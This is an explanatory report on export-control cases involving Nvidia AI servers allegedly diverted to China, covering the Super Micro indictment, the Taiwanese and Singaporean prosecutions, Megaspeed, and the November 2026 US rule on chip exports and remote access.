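The compliance staff at Super Micro Computer, a server maker in San Jose, California, did more checking than most sellers in the chip cases. They held back shipments to a fast-growing customer and audited it twice. American prosecutors allege that the customer sent the servers to China anyway, and that a co-founder of Super Micro helped it deceive the auditors.

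Prosecutors in New York filed the indictment under seal on 17 March 2026 and made it public two days later, according to Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). It charges Supermicro co-founder Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, who sat on the board and ran business development; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, general manager of the Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". Sun has since pleaded guilty. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and Chang has not appeared in court, so the accusations against them remain unproven.

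### The pass-through buyer

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes the alleged route. Liaw and Chang had executives of a Southeast Asian firm, which the indictment calls Company-1, order servers as if for the firm's own use. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States and sent them to its facilities in Taiwan, and from there they went to Company-1. A logistics company then repacked them in unmarked boxes and shipped them to China. The servers contained Nvidia's H100, H200 and B200 chips, and neither the defendants nor Super Micro had a licence to send them to China.

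On this route, American customs officers may have seen only a manufacturer shipping goods to its own branch, and Taiwanese officers may have seen only a sale to a customer in Southeast Asia.

Alan Hsu, the Texas dealer in the Gatekeeper case, had to convince Lenovo's staff that his customers were genuine. Company-1 allegedly had insiders at the seller to vouch for it, as the false customers of MKS Instruments did.

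Company-1 was Super Micro's eleventh-largest customer in the fiscal year that ended in June 2024, accounting for $99.7 million in revenue, according to *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers to China* (Gerut, 2026). Prosecutors put Company-1's purchases in 2024 and 2025 at about $2.5 billion, so nearly all of them must have come in the eighteen months after that fiscal year, at more than ten times the earlier rate. A company in the AI business can genuinely grow that fast, but it would need somewhere to run so many servers.

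Accounts differ slightly on when the scheme began. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* gives October 2023, the month the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) widened its chip rules, while the Justice Department counts Company-1's purchases only from 2024. Both dates can be right if the men started planning before the large orders came in.

The press has also identified the parties more specifically than the indictment does. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* describes the buyer as a Thai corporation and the recipient as the Chinese technology company Alibaba, which denies receiving the servers.

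The alleged diversion was fastest in the spring of 2025. Between late April and mid-May, at least $510 million worth of servers went to China, about a fifth of Company-1's total purchases by value. That would buy about 1,800 H100 servers at the price of about $280,000 each in the order described in the Earthmade indictment, or fewer if many of them held the more expensive B200.

The timing fits the AI Diffusion Rule, which was due to take effect on 13 May 2025 but was later dropped. Gerut reports that in January Liaw texted an executive of Company-1, "We need to speed these up before May 13!" A few days later he offered to ship 512 B200 chips by February. These messages are weaker evidence than they seem, because an honest customer in Southeast Asia would also have wanted its servers before it needed a licence.

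Two later exchanges look worse for Liaw. In March 2025 the executive sent him a news article about people accused of smuggling Nvidia chips to China and wrote, "I'm very concerned Wally." Liaw allegedly tried to reassure him and kept asking about orders. In August a broker sent Liaw a Justice Department announcement of more arrests for chip smuggling, and he replied with several sobbing-face emojis. A supplier who believed his customer was keeping the servers would have little reason to be upset, although the full conversations may allow another reading.

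### The company's audits

As Company-1's orders grew, Super Micro's compliance team put holds on shipments and began an audit in late 2024. The defendants allegedly exchanged draft answers containing false information about Company-1's sales and operations. They also pressured members of the compliance team, according to the indictment as quoted in CRN's *Supermicro Co-Founder, Two Others Charged In Alleged Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Operation*. Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor, a Super Micro employee, to do the inspection.

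Chang is also accused of helping to produce false leases meant to show that Company-1 had enough data-centre space for everything it was buying. The compliance team could have checked the leases without relying on the customer, by having an auditor call the landlord and visit the address to see whether the site had enough power and cooling. A power supply is much harder to fake than a lease, because two thousand servers with eight H100s each can draw about 20 megawatts, and few buildings have that much.

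The second audit, in August 2025, was supposed to be more rigorous. By then the real servers had allegedly gone to China, and Sun and Chang had filled Company-1's rented warehouses with "dummy" servers, non-working replicas in Super Micro boxes. Sun had estimated that this would take about 100 people. The indictment alleges that Super Micro's compliance employee was elsewhere during the audit, "enjoying entertainment" at Company-1's expense.

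Sun afterwards texted Liaw that the audit had gone smoothly and had covered 2,107 units in three warehouses. Liaw replied, "That's spectacular!" and placed new orders within days, according to Gerut. The figure of 2,107 comes from Sun's text to a co-defendant, and no independent count supports it. It is also unclear how many of the units were replicas. Gerut writes of hundreds in August, while the Justice Department mentions thousands but doesn't say how many were in the warehouses for that audit.

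Even an accurate count would have shown only how many boxes were in the warehouses, so an auditor also needed to compare the total with Super Micro's sales records. At $280,000 each, $2.5 billion would buy nearly 9,000 servers, more than four times the 2,107 in Sun's message. Newer models cost more, but the average price would have to be almost $1.2 million for 2,107 servers to account for all the purchases. The auditors may have been checking only recent orders, since the $510 million shipped in the spring would have bought roughly the number Sun reported, but in that case somebody should have asked where the other servers were.

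Keeping the servers in warehouses was itself suspicious. AI servers lose value as faster ones come out, so a company that needs them for its own work installs them quickly. Company-1 had supposedly spent hundreds of millions of dollars on machines that were still in their boxes months later. There can be innocent reasons, such as a delay in building a data centre, but in that case the customer could have shown the auditors the building site.

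A better audit would also have kept the people who profited from the sale from choosing the auditor. Chang managed an office that handled the orders, yet he allegedly picked a sympathetic inspector for the first audit and helped control access during the audits. An outside auditor who reported directly to the board members with no part in sales would have been harder to influence. Reporting to the full board would have included Liaw, who was a member.

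### The Commerce Department's inspection

In December 2025 BIS sent its own officer for a post-shipment verification, a visit to check that the buyer still has the goods and is using them as declared. If Company-1 was in a country such as Thailand, Super Micro probably did not need a licence to supply it, and no American official would have had to vet it as an end user before the servers shipped.

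Prosecutors say that Sun and another broker prepared for the visit with some of the replicas left over from August. They used a hair dryer to remove and attach labels and serial-number stickers, then put the replicas back into the manufacturer's boxes. During the visit, Sun allegedly introduced himself as "Michael", an employee of Company-1's law firm, and answered the officer's questions.

An officer inspecting a warehouse can count boxes, compare serial numbers with a list and question the people showing him around. The defendants had allegedly faked the evidence for all three checks. Serial numbers on stickers are especially weak evidence because anyone who knows the right number can print a new sticker.

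Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, use the case to show what inspectors should guard against. They recommend that the buyer submit its representatives' names and credentials in advance, so that inspectors can compare them with the people who turn up. That would have made it riskier for Sun to pose as Michael, though Company-1 could have put a false name on the list. Avellar and Grunewald also want inspectors to check labels for tampering and test whether the equipment works.

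A working AI chip, unlike a replica, contains a unique cryptographic key that it can use to answer a challenge and prove its identity, a process called attestation. Avellar and Grunewald suggest reading serial numbers first and then confirming some of them by attestation. The inspector has to choose which machines to test, because otherwise the buyer can keep a few real ones to show him.

Detecting replicas does not require testing many servers. If one server in ten is a replica, a random sample of 22 has a 90 per cent chance of including at least one (1 − 0.9²²). Prosecutors allege that all the machines staged in August were replicas, in which case testing one would have been enough. Few warehouses have enough power to run such servers, but an officer could have chosen several boxes, sealed them and had them switched on in a nearby data centre.

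Inspectors also need to know what should be there. American export filings record how many servers have left the country, but most foreign buyers do not have to keep an inventory for BIS. The officer could have asked Super Micro for the serial numbers of everything it had sold to Company-1. But if the servers had left by May, an inspection in December could not have kept them out of China, though it could have helped investigators and stopped later orders.

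The Justice Department calls the staging an "attempt" to pass the inspection and does not say whether it deceived the officer. Surveillance cameras recorded the two brokers at work, but the department has not said whose cameras they were or when agents obtained the pictures. Prosecutors filed the indictment only about three months later, so they may have already suspected Company-1. In that case, the visit was useful mainly because it led Sun to lie to a federal officer.

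### Sun's plea and Liaw's trial

Liaw pleaded not guilty on 1 April 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro co-founder pleads not guilty to smuggling billions of dollars of Nvidia* reports that Sun also pleaded not guilty at that hearing. Sun changed his plea on 8 October.

Sun pleaded guilty to four counts. Three match the original charges of conspiring to violate export controls, to smuggle goods and to defraud the United States. The first carries up to 20 years in prison and the other two up to five years each. The Indian Express describes the fourth count as conspiracy to obstruct justice, while The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case* describes it as obstruction itself. The March indictment did not include this count, so prosecutors must have added it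 later. The staged inspection is the most obvious basis.

Sun entered the plea under an agreement with prosecutors, who have not disclosed its terms or whether he will testify. The judge will sentence him on 8 September 2027, eleven months after the plea. The delay would allow him to testify against Liaw first, but it doesn't prove that he has promised to.

A conspiracy needs at least two people, so Sun's plea implies that somebody else took part, but it does not establish that this was Liaw or Chang. If Sun testifies, he can explain the messages and say who gave the instructions, but the defence will point out that he lied to an inspector and hopes for a shorter sentence. The defence will find it harder to attack the texts and camera footage on such grounds, although the footage shows Sun and not Liaw.

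Judge Edgardo Ramos set Liaw's trial for 2 November 2026 and released him on a $5 million bond. Constantin (2026), in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, reported on 10 October that Liaw still denied the charges. It is unclear whether the trial opened on that date. After 13 November, Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion* still described the allegations as not established in court, which suggests there was no verdict by then.

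The easing of the H200 rules, which complicated the Gatekeeper prosecution, would help Liaw less, because the servers he allegedly diverted also included B200s.

Chang, a Taiwanese citizen, remains a fugitive. The United States has no extradition treaty with Taiwan, so if he is there, American prosecutors have no ordinary way to bring him to New York.

### Super Micro's position

Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro, and they treat its compliance team as a target of the deception. The company's chief executive, Charles Liang, wrote in March that the company was "deeply saddened and shocked" by the allegations. Super Micro dismissed Sun, put Liaw and Chang on leave and later cut ties with both. Liaw left the board the day after his arrest, according to Fortune (2026).

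In April the independent directors announced an investigation of the alleged conduct and the company's trade compliance, with help from a law firm and a consultancy. In August the company said the review had found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the alleged scheme, according to UA.News' *Supermicro appoints Mark Long as CFO*. That finding does not cover Liaw, who was a senior manager until March. UA.News' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in China technology case* reports a stronger claim by the company, that those managers did not know.

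The National Law Review observes that Super Micro's defence rests on its lack of knowledge and on a compliance programme that it reasonably believed to be effective. That may not be enough, because under American law a company can be guilty of crimes that employees commit in the course of their work and at least partly for its benefit, even if other managers know nothing. Company-1's orders brought Super Micro a great deal of revenue. Prosecutors may still decide not to charge a company whose own staff tried to stop the shipments.

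Super Micro has disclosed a grand jury subpoena that covers the charges against Liaw, its compliance programme and its internal controls. Receiving a subpoena does not make the company a suspect. Shareholders have sued Super Micro, accusing it of concealing its dependence on illicit sales to China. In November, Singapore's Home Affairs Ministry said that it too had been investigating Super Micro and had received only limited cooperation, which the company disputes.

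Super Micro had already pleaded guilty in 2006 to illegally exporting computer equipment to Iran. It had sent servers and other hardware there through a distributor in Dubai between 2001 and 2003, while Khan's network was using the city as a depot for Libya's centrifuge parts. BIS alleged that the company's senior director of strategic sales knew or had reason to know of the embargo. Liaw and the other founders faced no charges. The company paid about $455,000 to three government departments, and the sentencing memorandum described the fines as "sufficient to deter other companies from committing similar crimes". The compliance programme it set up at the time of the case was the forerunner of the one that Liaw and Chang allegedly deceived.

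### The Keelung indictment

Taiwan has also been building cases. Investigators there searched the homes of six people and, according to Tom's Hardware, some Super Micro offices. The company denied that anyone had raided its premises and said it had given the police access to the computers of the employees under investigation. It later dismissed several employees.

In August 2026 prosecutors in Keelung, a port city in northern Taiwan, indicted nine people over 130 servers with Nvidia B300 chips. The prosecutors allege that 74 of the servers reached China. At the usual eight chips per server, that would be 592 chips, far fewer than in the New York case. But the B300, which is not listed in the New York indictment, is faster than the B200, and BIS would almost certainly have refused a licence for it. Tom's Hardware mentions the nine alongside the Super Micro investigation, but that does not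 establish that they worked with Liaw, Chang or Sun.

Sending these servers on from Taiwan without an American licence can break American law, but Taiwanese courts apply Taiwanese law. Taiwan's Foreign Trade Act requires a permit to export what it calls strategic high-tech commodities. As the Act stood in 2025, an exporter who shipped them to a restricted area without a permit could face up to five years in prison. But Taiwan treated China as a restricted area only for certain goods, mainly chipmaking equipment. For other listed goods, the usual penalty was an administrative fine.

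A prosecutor who wanted a prison sentence for sending AI servers to China therefore had a strong reason to look for false papers. Taiwan's criminal code punishes people who knowingly make false entries in business documents, and an exporter who hides the real destination has often made some. A court can convict on this charge without deciding whether the servers were controlled. But the charge covers the false entry, not the export itself, so an exporter who openly declared China as the destination might face only a fine.

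In June 2025 Taiwan had also added the Chinese companies Huawei and SMIC to its list of parties that exporters need a permit to sell strategic goods to. The listing makes direct sales to either company harder, but it does little to stop a buyer like Company-1, which was named on the purchase orders and allegedly passed the servers to someone else.

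## The Singapore fraud case and Megaspeed's data centres

Prosecutors in Singapore, like those in Taiwan, have built their AI server case on allegations of false statements. Singapore has had a strategic goods law since 2003 and applies internationally agreed export controls. But its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, said in February 2025 that it had no legal obligation to enforce another country's unilateral controls, according to Malay Mail's *Nvidia chips for DeepSeek?* (2025). The American chip rules are unilateral, so a company in Singapore can break American law by sending an Nvidia server to China without necessarily committing an export offence at home.

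Singapore's customs officers also see few of the chips sold there, because many customers are invoiced in Singapore but receive the goods somewhere else. Yong reports in *Singapore case against three on AI chip fraud charges adjourned* that the country accounted for 18 per cent of Nvidia's revenue in a recent fiscal year, but that goods shipped there brought in less than 2 per cent.

### Fraud against the supplier

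The case began with an anonymous tip. K Shanmugam, the minister for law and home affairs, said neither the United States nor any other government had asked for the investigation, according to CNA's *Probe on Nvidia exports*. On 26 February 2025 police searched 22 locations, and the next day prosecutors charged two Singaporeans, Alan Wei and Aaron Woon, and a Chinese citizen, Li Ming. Dell and Super Micro had supplied servers to companies in Singapore, which sent them on to Malaysia. In March prosecutors told the court that the case involved US$390 million in transactions, according to Reuters' *Singapore prosecutors say US server fraud case involves $390 million of transactions* (2025).

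The men face charges of fraud by false representation under section 424B of Singapore's Penal Code, each carrying up to 20 years in prison. The alleged victims are the suppliers. Prosecutors have to prove that the accused dishonestly misled a supplier, for example about who would use the servers. They don't have to prove that the servers held controlled chips or reached China. Such a charge suits a transit state, whose police can seize contracts and e-mails on their own territory but have "no visibility beyond our borders", as Shanmugam put it.

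The same law is of little use if the supplier asks no questions, because there may be no false statement to prosecute. A buyer who openly told Dell that the servers were for a customer in China would not commit this fraud either, although Dell would presumably refuse the order. In effect, Singapore relies on American companies to question buyers, and punishes people who deceive the companies' compliance staff.

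### The accused

The case has grown since the first charges. Wei was chief executive of Aperia International, Woon its head of sales and Jenny Lim its chief financial officer. Prosecutors charged Lim in April 2026, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Fourth Individual Charged In Relation To The Case Involving Fraud* (2026). In July they added money laundering charges and charged companies for the first time. The Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026) names Asus as a third supplier and says Aperia's officers made the alleged false statements between November 2023 and February 2025.

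In November 2026 prosecutors charged a fifth person, Shi Bingzhe, according to The Straits Times' *Man handed 41 charges in relation to Nvidia chips case in Singapore*. He was a director of one company that bought servers from Aperia and chief operating officer of another. All the cases were still pending at the end of that month.

| Accused | Alleged role | Charges |
|---|---|---|
| Alan Wei | Chief executive of the Aperia companies | 8 of fraud, 3 of money laundering |
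| Aaron Woon | Head of sales | 8 of fraud, 1 of money laundering |
| Jenny Lim | Chief financial officer | 8 of fraud, 1 of money laundering |
| Three Aperia companies | Falsely named as end users | 8 of fraud in total |
| Li Ming | Controller of Luxuriate Your Life | 2 of fraud, 1 of fraudulent trading, 2 others |
| Luxuriate Your Life | Falsely presented as a leasing company | 2 of fraud |
| Shi Bingzhe | Officer of Superphi and NJ Global Financial | 41 of acquiring the proceeds of crime |
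| Superphi and NJ Global Financial | Bought servers from Aperia | 41 of acquiring the proceeds of crime in total |

The charges against Shi extend the case to buyers further along the chain. Fakti.bg's *Fifth Defendant in Nvidia Chip Case in Singapore* reports that Superphi and NJ Global Financial bought 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions between May 2024 and February 2025. Police allege that the companies had reasonable grounds to believe the servers were the proceeds of crime, because Aperia had obtained them by fraud. If the courts accept this, Singapore can punish a later buyer who never spoke to Dell or Super Micro, still without applying an American export rule.

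The 917 servers were worth more than US$100 million. If the total was close to that figure, they averaged about $110,000 each, well below the roughly $280,000 given in the Earthmade indictment for a server with H100 chips. Some of the machines may therefore have held fewer or weaker chips. The authorities have said only that the servers may have contained Nvidia chips.

Wei and the Aperia companies are contesting all the charges. Their lawyers have asked the authorities to take "regulatory flux" into account, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chips case*. American chip rules changed repeatedly during those years, which might help explain why a buyer was unsure what he could export. The changes are a weaker answer to the charge that Aperia falsely claimed it would use the servers itself, because the truth of that claim did not depend on American rules.

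Police have also barred Wei from disposing of a house worth about S$55 million, which he allegedly bought partly with S$38 million in criminal proceeds. The order secured an asset that would be hard to replace, long before any verdict. Swiss judges, by contrast, suspected that the Tinners, who supplied Khan's network, had hidden some of their earnings before their trial.

The charges do not establish that the servers reached China, and Malaysia is the last destination that officials have confirmed. News reports have often linked the case to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, but Shanmugam said the case had nothing to do with suspicions that somebody had evaded the American controls. Reuters later corrected a story to remove DeepSeek and China because the media report it had relied on had dropped its mention of them, as Yong explains.

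### Malaysia's permits

Malaysia opened its own inquiry in March 2025. According to CNA's *Malaysia probes alleged Nvidia chips moved from Singapore*, trade minister Tengku Zafrul Abdul Aziz said that police and customs were investigating and that the government had no information so far that data centres were misusing their chips. A few weeks earlier, he had said that the country's Strategic Trade Act already governed the export and transit of strategic goods, including semiconductors.

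The Act proved insufficient in practice, so in July 2025 Malaysia began to require a permit for the export, transshipment or transit of high-performance US-origin AI chips, and told exporters to notify the authorities 30 days in advance. A trader who sends such chips to China without a permit can now be prosecuted in Malaysia, whereas SCOPE, the factory that made Khan's centrifuge casings, needed no permit. Malaysia has gone further than Singapore, which still relies on fraud law. A smuggler can try to avoid the permit by mislabelling the servers, but the police then have a local export offence to investigate.

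An export permit requirement does not apply to chips that stay in Malaysia while someone in China uses them over the internet. In November 2026 the government followed up with a disclosure plan for data centres. Disclosure will help most if it covers how many chips each building holds and which companies rent them, because customs officers cannot learn this from import declarations.

### A games company's overseas arm

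A company that rents out computing power has an obvious reason to buy thousands of AI servers. It doesn't need an AI project of its own, so a seller may not wonder what the servers are for. Li allegedly gave Super Micro this explanation, saying that Luxuriate Your Life would hold the servers and lease them to others.

Megaspeed International, also based in Singapore, is a far larger company in this business, with data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia. A Chinese video-game developer registered it in Singapore in 2015 as its overseas arm, 7Road International, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025* (2026). In March 2023 it took its present name, and all its shares passed to a British Virgin Islands company named after Alice Huang, a Hong Kong resident who became a director. By November she was no longer a director, and an entity owned by Tan Yong Pong,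 a Singaporean businessman, held the shares.

The ownership matters because the American rule of October 2023 also covers the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. A Singaporean owner put Megaspeed outside that rule on paper. The transfer came at about the time the rule took effect, which raises suspicion of a connection but does not prove one. In May 2026 Culper Research, a short seller, quoted a Megaspeed employee as saying that Alice Huang was "actually still our boss". Megaspeed says she left in August 2025. Short sellers profit when a share price falls, so Culper's claim needs independent support.

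Megaspeed's total assets rose about 90-fold during 2024, to almost $3 billion. Press investigations in October 2025 put its purchases of Nvidia chips at about $2 billion. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* describes the $2 billion as the value of chips that Megaspeed allegedly helped to move to China, which is a much stronger claim. Bloomberg later counted at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware imported through Megaspeed's affiliates up to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist*. That count may include more affiliates or a longer period than the $2 billion figure.

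### Moved or rented

There are two suspicions about Megaspeed, and they call for different evidence. One is that somebody moved its chips to China. The other is that the chips stayed in Southeast Asia and Chinese companies used them remotely. Megaspeed has so much hardware that both could be true, but of different servers.

Moving the chips to China without an American licence would be diversion. If Megaspeed had promised its suppliers that the servers would stay in Malaysia, moving them could also be fraud in Singapore. To prove it, investigators would have to show that servers were missing from the data centres or were in China.

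Electricity records could help show whether the chips stayed in the data centres. At the Earthmade price, $4.6 billion would buy about 16,000 servers, which would draw roughly 160 megawatts when fully used, not counting cooling. If the data centres used only a small part of that, Megaspeed would need to explain where the other machines were. High consumption would suggest that most of the chips had stayed, but it would not identify their users.

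Inspectors found some of Megaspeed's equipment still in boxes. That equipment had not gone to China, but it was not earning money from cloud customers either. The Super Micro case makes this finding harder to interpret, because the boxes at Company-1's warehouses allegedly held replicas.

Renting is harder to judge legally. Many companies thought the American controls depended on where the chips were and which company received them. On that reading, a cloud provider without a Chinese parent could lawfully buy chips for Malaysia and rent them to a customer in China. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said its existing rule had always been wider. The rule covers exports "for" a company headquartered in China. BIS now says this includes cases in which the Chinese company bought the chips, directly or indirectly,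 or remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing capacity.

If BIS is right, some past rentals were illegal even though no chip entered China. BIS advised companies that had broken the rule to report themselves. The law firm has some reason to put "clarification" in quotation marks, since it is hard to derive the half-of-capacity test from the word "for". A court might give limited weight to an explanation that BIS published years after the sale. In a criminal case, prosecutors would also have to show that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful, which would be difficult if exporters and their lawyers had openly read the rule differently.

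BIS has since added Megaspeed and Apex Enterprise Solutions, a company owned by the Chinese technology group Alibaba, to the Entity List. The Straits Times reports that Apex had a financial arrangement with Speedmatrix, one of Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiaries. If Alibaba paid for chips through that arrangement, or used most of a data centre's capacity, the deal might have needed a licence under BIS's interpretation of the rules, but neither would show that anybody had moved the chips.

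Megaspeed says it runs a lawful business and obeys American export controls. In December 2025 it said there was "no evidence" of illicit transfers, and it has hired lawyers to investigate. Nvidia said in October 2025 that it had visited Megaspeed's sites and found no reason to believe that chips had been diverted. Such a visit can help show whether chips are missing, but it is much less useful for finding out who was logged in to them.

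### Two governments, one company

Singapore's police began investigating Megaspeed in February 2025, as part of the inquiry that led to the Aperia charges. American officials had opened their own investigation in 2024. Singapore learned of it only when a BIS inspection team visited Megaspeed on 24 June 2025, according to a Home Affairs Ministry statement summarised in The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences* (2026).

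On the day of the inspection, police interviewed Alice Huang, whom the ministry identified as a former chief executive and chairperson, and impounded her passport. In February 2026 they concluded that there was not enough evidence that she had committed an offence over possibly inaccurate declarations about server purchases. They gave her a stern warning for providing inaccurate information that played down her role in Megaspeed, returned her passport and barred her from re-entering Singapore. The warning somewhat supports the claim that she had more influence than the company's records indicate. Police are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people, none of whom has been in Singapore since the inquiry began.

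The Megaspeed case is harder to prove than the one against Aperia. If a company promised to use the servers itself and then sold them to Superphi, the sales records can show that the promise was false. The police investigating Megaspeed need records from abroad to find out whether servers went on from Malaysia to another country, contrary to declarations made in Singapore.

The ministry says that Singapore asked the Justice Department and the FBI several times from September 2025 for help getting information from Super Micro, and received little. Super Micro replied that it had answered every request from Singapore and that Megaspeed had never been its customer, according to The Straits Times' *What is Super Micro, the firm named in Singapore’s AI chips probe?*. Even so, Super Micro may have records about other companies in the investigation. German prosecutors had similar difficulties in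 the case of Gotthard Lerch.

The American investigation moved slowly too. In May 2025 the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its internal "no sell" list. But according to Tom's Hardware, The New York Times reported that Speedmatrix kept receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips for eight months. The chips may have come from Nvidia or from third parties, and the claim that they then went to China remains an allegation. Nvidia says the Commerce Department had allowed it to ship to Megaspeed. That would explain any direct deliveries but would also mean the "no sell" list was less strict than its name suggests. At the time, no American law barred sales to Megaspeed by name.

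In mid-November 2026 the Commerce and Justice departments confirmed a criminal investigation of Megaspeed. They promised to pursue "any criminal conduct that may have occurred", without alleging that any had. Prosecutors had not announced charges against the company by the end of the month.

On 23 November BIS added Megaspeed and six related companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to its Entity List, with a presumption of denial for licences, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban* reports that BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies could divert advanced computing products. Such a listing requires much less evidence than a criminal conviction, but this one came 17 months after Nvidia's own ban and cannot recover hardware that Megaspeed already has.

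Senator Pete Ricketts asked why it had taken so long to blacklist Megaspeed. The Business Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed chip firm linked to Nvidia scandal* reports that BIS had added nobody to the list since October 2025 and that, according to Reuters, Washington was holding back more than 100 other listings to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. The same concern may have delayed the decision on Megaspeed, although Megaspeed is a Singaporean company.

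Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, noticed that the listing lacks the usual footnote extending a ban to foreign-made goods that contain American technology. This could be a serious gap, because Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan. BIS rejects his reading and says exporting advanced AI chips to Megaspeed is now unlawful wherever they are made. It already claims authority over such chips under a separate worldwide rule, so its position does not depend entirely on the footnote.

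### The rule of November 2026

A week before the listing, BIS had released a rule that deals with both suspicions. It took effect on 19 November 2026.

Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips and servers to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, a requirement meant to make physical diversion harder. BIS decides case by case, considering national security, the strength of the country's export controls and its cooperation with American enforcement, according to the National Law Review (2026). Malaysia and Singapore therefore have a commercial reason to act against diversion, since a poor record could lead BIS to refuse a licence for their data centres' next shipment. Holland & Knight report that a separate requirement covers exports to the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved companies.

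Buyers with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt in the five countries if somebody reports each transaction to BIS by the first business day of the following month. The reports must identify the parties and their ultimate parents, the product, the quantity and the destination. They will give BIS a list of what each buyer should have, which could have helped its officer when inspecting Company-1's warehouse.

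The rule on remote access applies worldwide. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips are going to a data centre that provides more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP) to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. An H100 has the same TPP as an H200, 989 × 16 = 15,824. The limit is therefore:

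12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 H100 chips

Ninety-four servers with eight H100s each stay just below the limit, and adding a ninety-fifth exceeds it. For the faster B200, which has a TPP of about 36,000, the limit is about 333 chips.

At 40 per cent of their top speed, 758 H100s would need a little over a year to perform 10^25 operations, the training threshold in the European Union's AI Act. A Chinese company can therefore still rent enough chips to do research, train smaller models or run a finished model for its customers, but training a large model would take too long to be practical. The limit is also less than one per cent of the about 130,000 H100s that Megaspeed's $4.6 billion would buy at the Earthmade price.

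BIS's reading of its older rule still matters because it can apply to rentals below the new limit. If a Chinese company rents 4,000 of a data centre's 10,000 H100s, it uses less than half of the capacity, but the chips' combined TPP of about 63 million is far above the limit. If it rents all 700 chips in a small data centre, it stays under the limit but is the only user, so the exporter might need a licence under the older rule.

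BIS adds up the capacity of data centres that share computing work, so an operator cannot avoid the limit simply by splitting a customer's work between two buildings. BIS counts data centres that do not share work separately, which leaves a customer some room to rent below the limit in several places. But unconnected sites would be of limited use for training a large model.

The rule also covers indirect access, such as when a company outside China rents the chips to train a model for a Chinese company. Exporters must obtain information about the data centre's customer checks, including whether Chinese companies own or control any of its customers. The National Law Review treats a refusal to provide this information as a red flag that the exporter must resolve before shipping. Holland & Knight read the rule more strictly and say BIS will presume the exporter knew of the forbidden use.

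These checks have the same weakness as an end-user statement, because a front company can rent chips as well as buy them. When it rents, it needs no warehouse for an inspector to visit. But the operator knows more than a hardware seller because it keeps dealing with the customer after the sale. It can see who pays each month, how much computing the customer uses and often where the connections come from.

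BIS made an exception for computing used only for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or content each user sees. Operators must file a report to use the exception. It could be hard to enforce, because the same chips can train other kinds of models and an inspector who counts servers cannot see what they are calculating.

Data centres that were selling Chinese companies more than the permitted amount before the rule came out have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue. BIS is accepting comments on the whole rule until 19 January and could still change it.

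## How many chips get through

The American chip-smuggling cases involve about $3 billion worth of chips and servers, but that total leaves out shipments that nobody noticed and those that investigators have not yet made public. For example, prosecutors did not charge Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer, until September 2026 over servers he allegedly exported in 2023 and 2024.

The sum can also be too high, because prosecutors often give the value of what defendants bought or tried to export. The $2.5 billion in the Super Micro case is the value of what Company-1 bought. The indictment gives a figure for goods that reached China, $510 million, but it covers only a few weeks in 2025. In the Singapore fraud case, officials have not confirmed that any server went beyond Malaysia.

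### Customs records, sellers and prices

Comparing two countries' customs records is one way to look for unreported shipments. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to *Geopolitics of AI*, a list of findings by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing. Epoch considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion worth of smuggled chips. An exporter who hides the destination from Malaysian officials may still declare the goods in China, where it is legal to sell them.

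Part of such a gap can have innocent causes. Customs services often record imports by country of manufacture, so China may record a server made in Malaysia and sold through Singapore as an import from Malaysia, while Malaysia records it as an export to Singapore. The category may also include servers without AI chips.

Import figures alone are weaker evidence. Malaysia imported $6.45 billion of GPUs in the first four months of 2025, more than in all of 2024, according to TrendForce's *Malaysia’s April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025). But the country was building data centres, and honest buyers also had reason to hurry because the AI Diffusion Rule, which never took effect, was due to start in May.

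Smuggled chips are rarely named openly in documents. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit, searched Chinese purchasing records and trade data. It found records of Chinese institutions buying 56 chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. C4ADS says its findings "almost certainly understate" the trade, since it counted only chips named explicitly in the records.

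Sellers claim to have smuggled far more chips. Allen's *Written Testimony* to a House committee cites interviews by The Information with members of eight smuggling networks, each of which offered some evidence of H100 deals worth more than $100 million. In one reported deal, 2,400 H100s sold for $120 million, or $50,000 each. At that price, the eight networks would have sold at least 16,000 chips in total. Even so, smugglers may exaggerate to attract customers.

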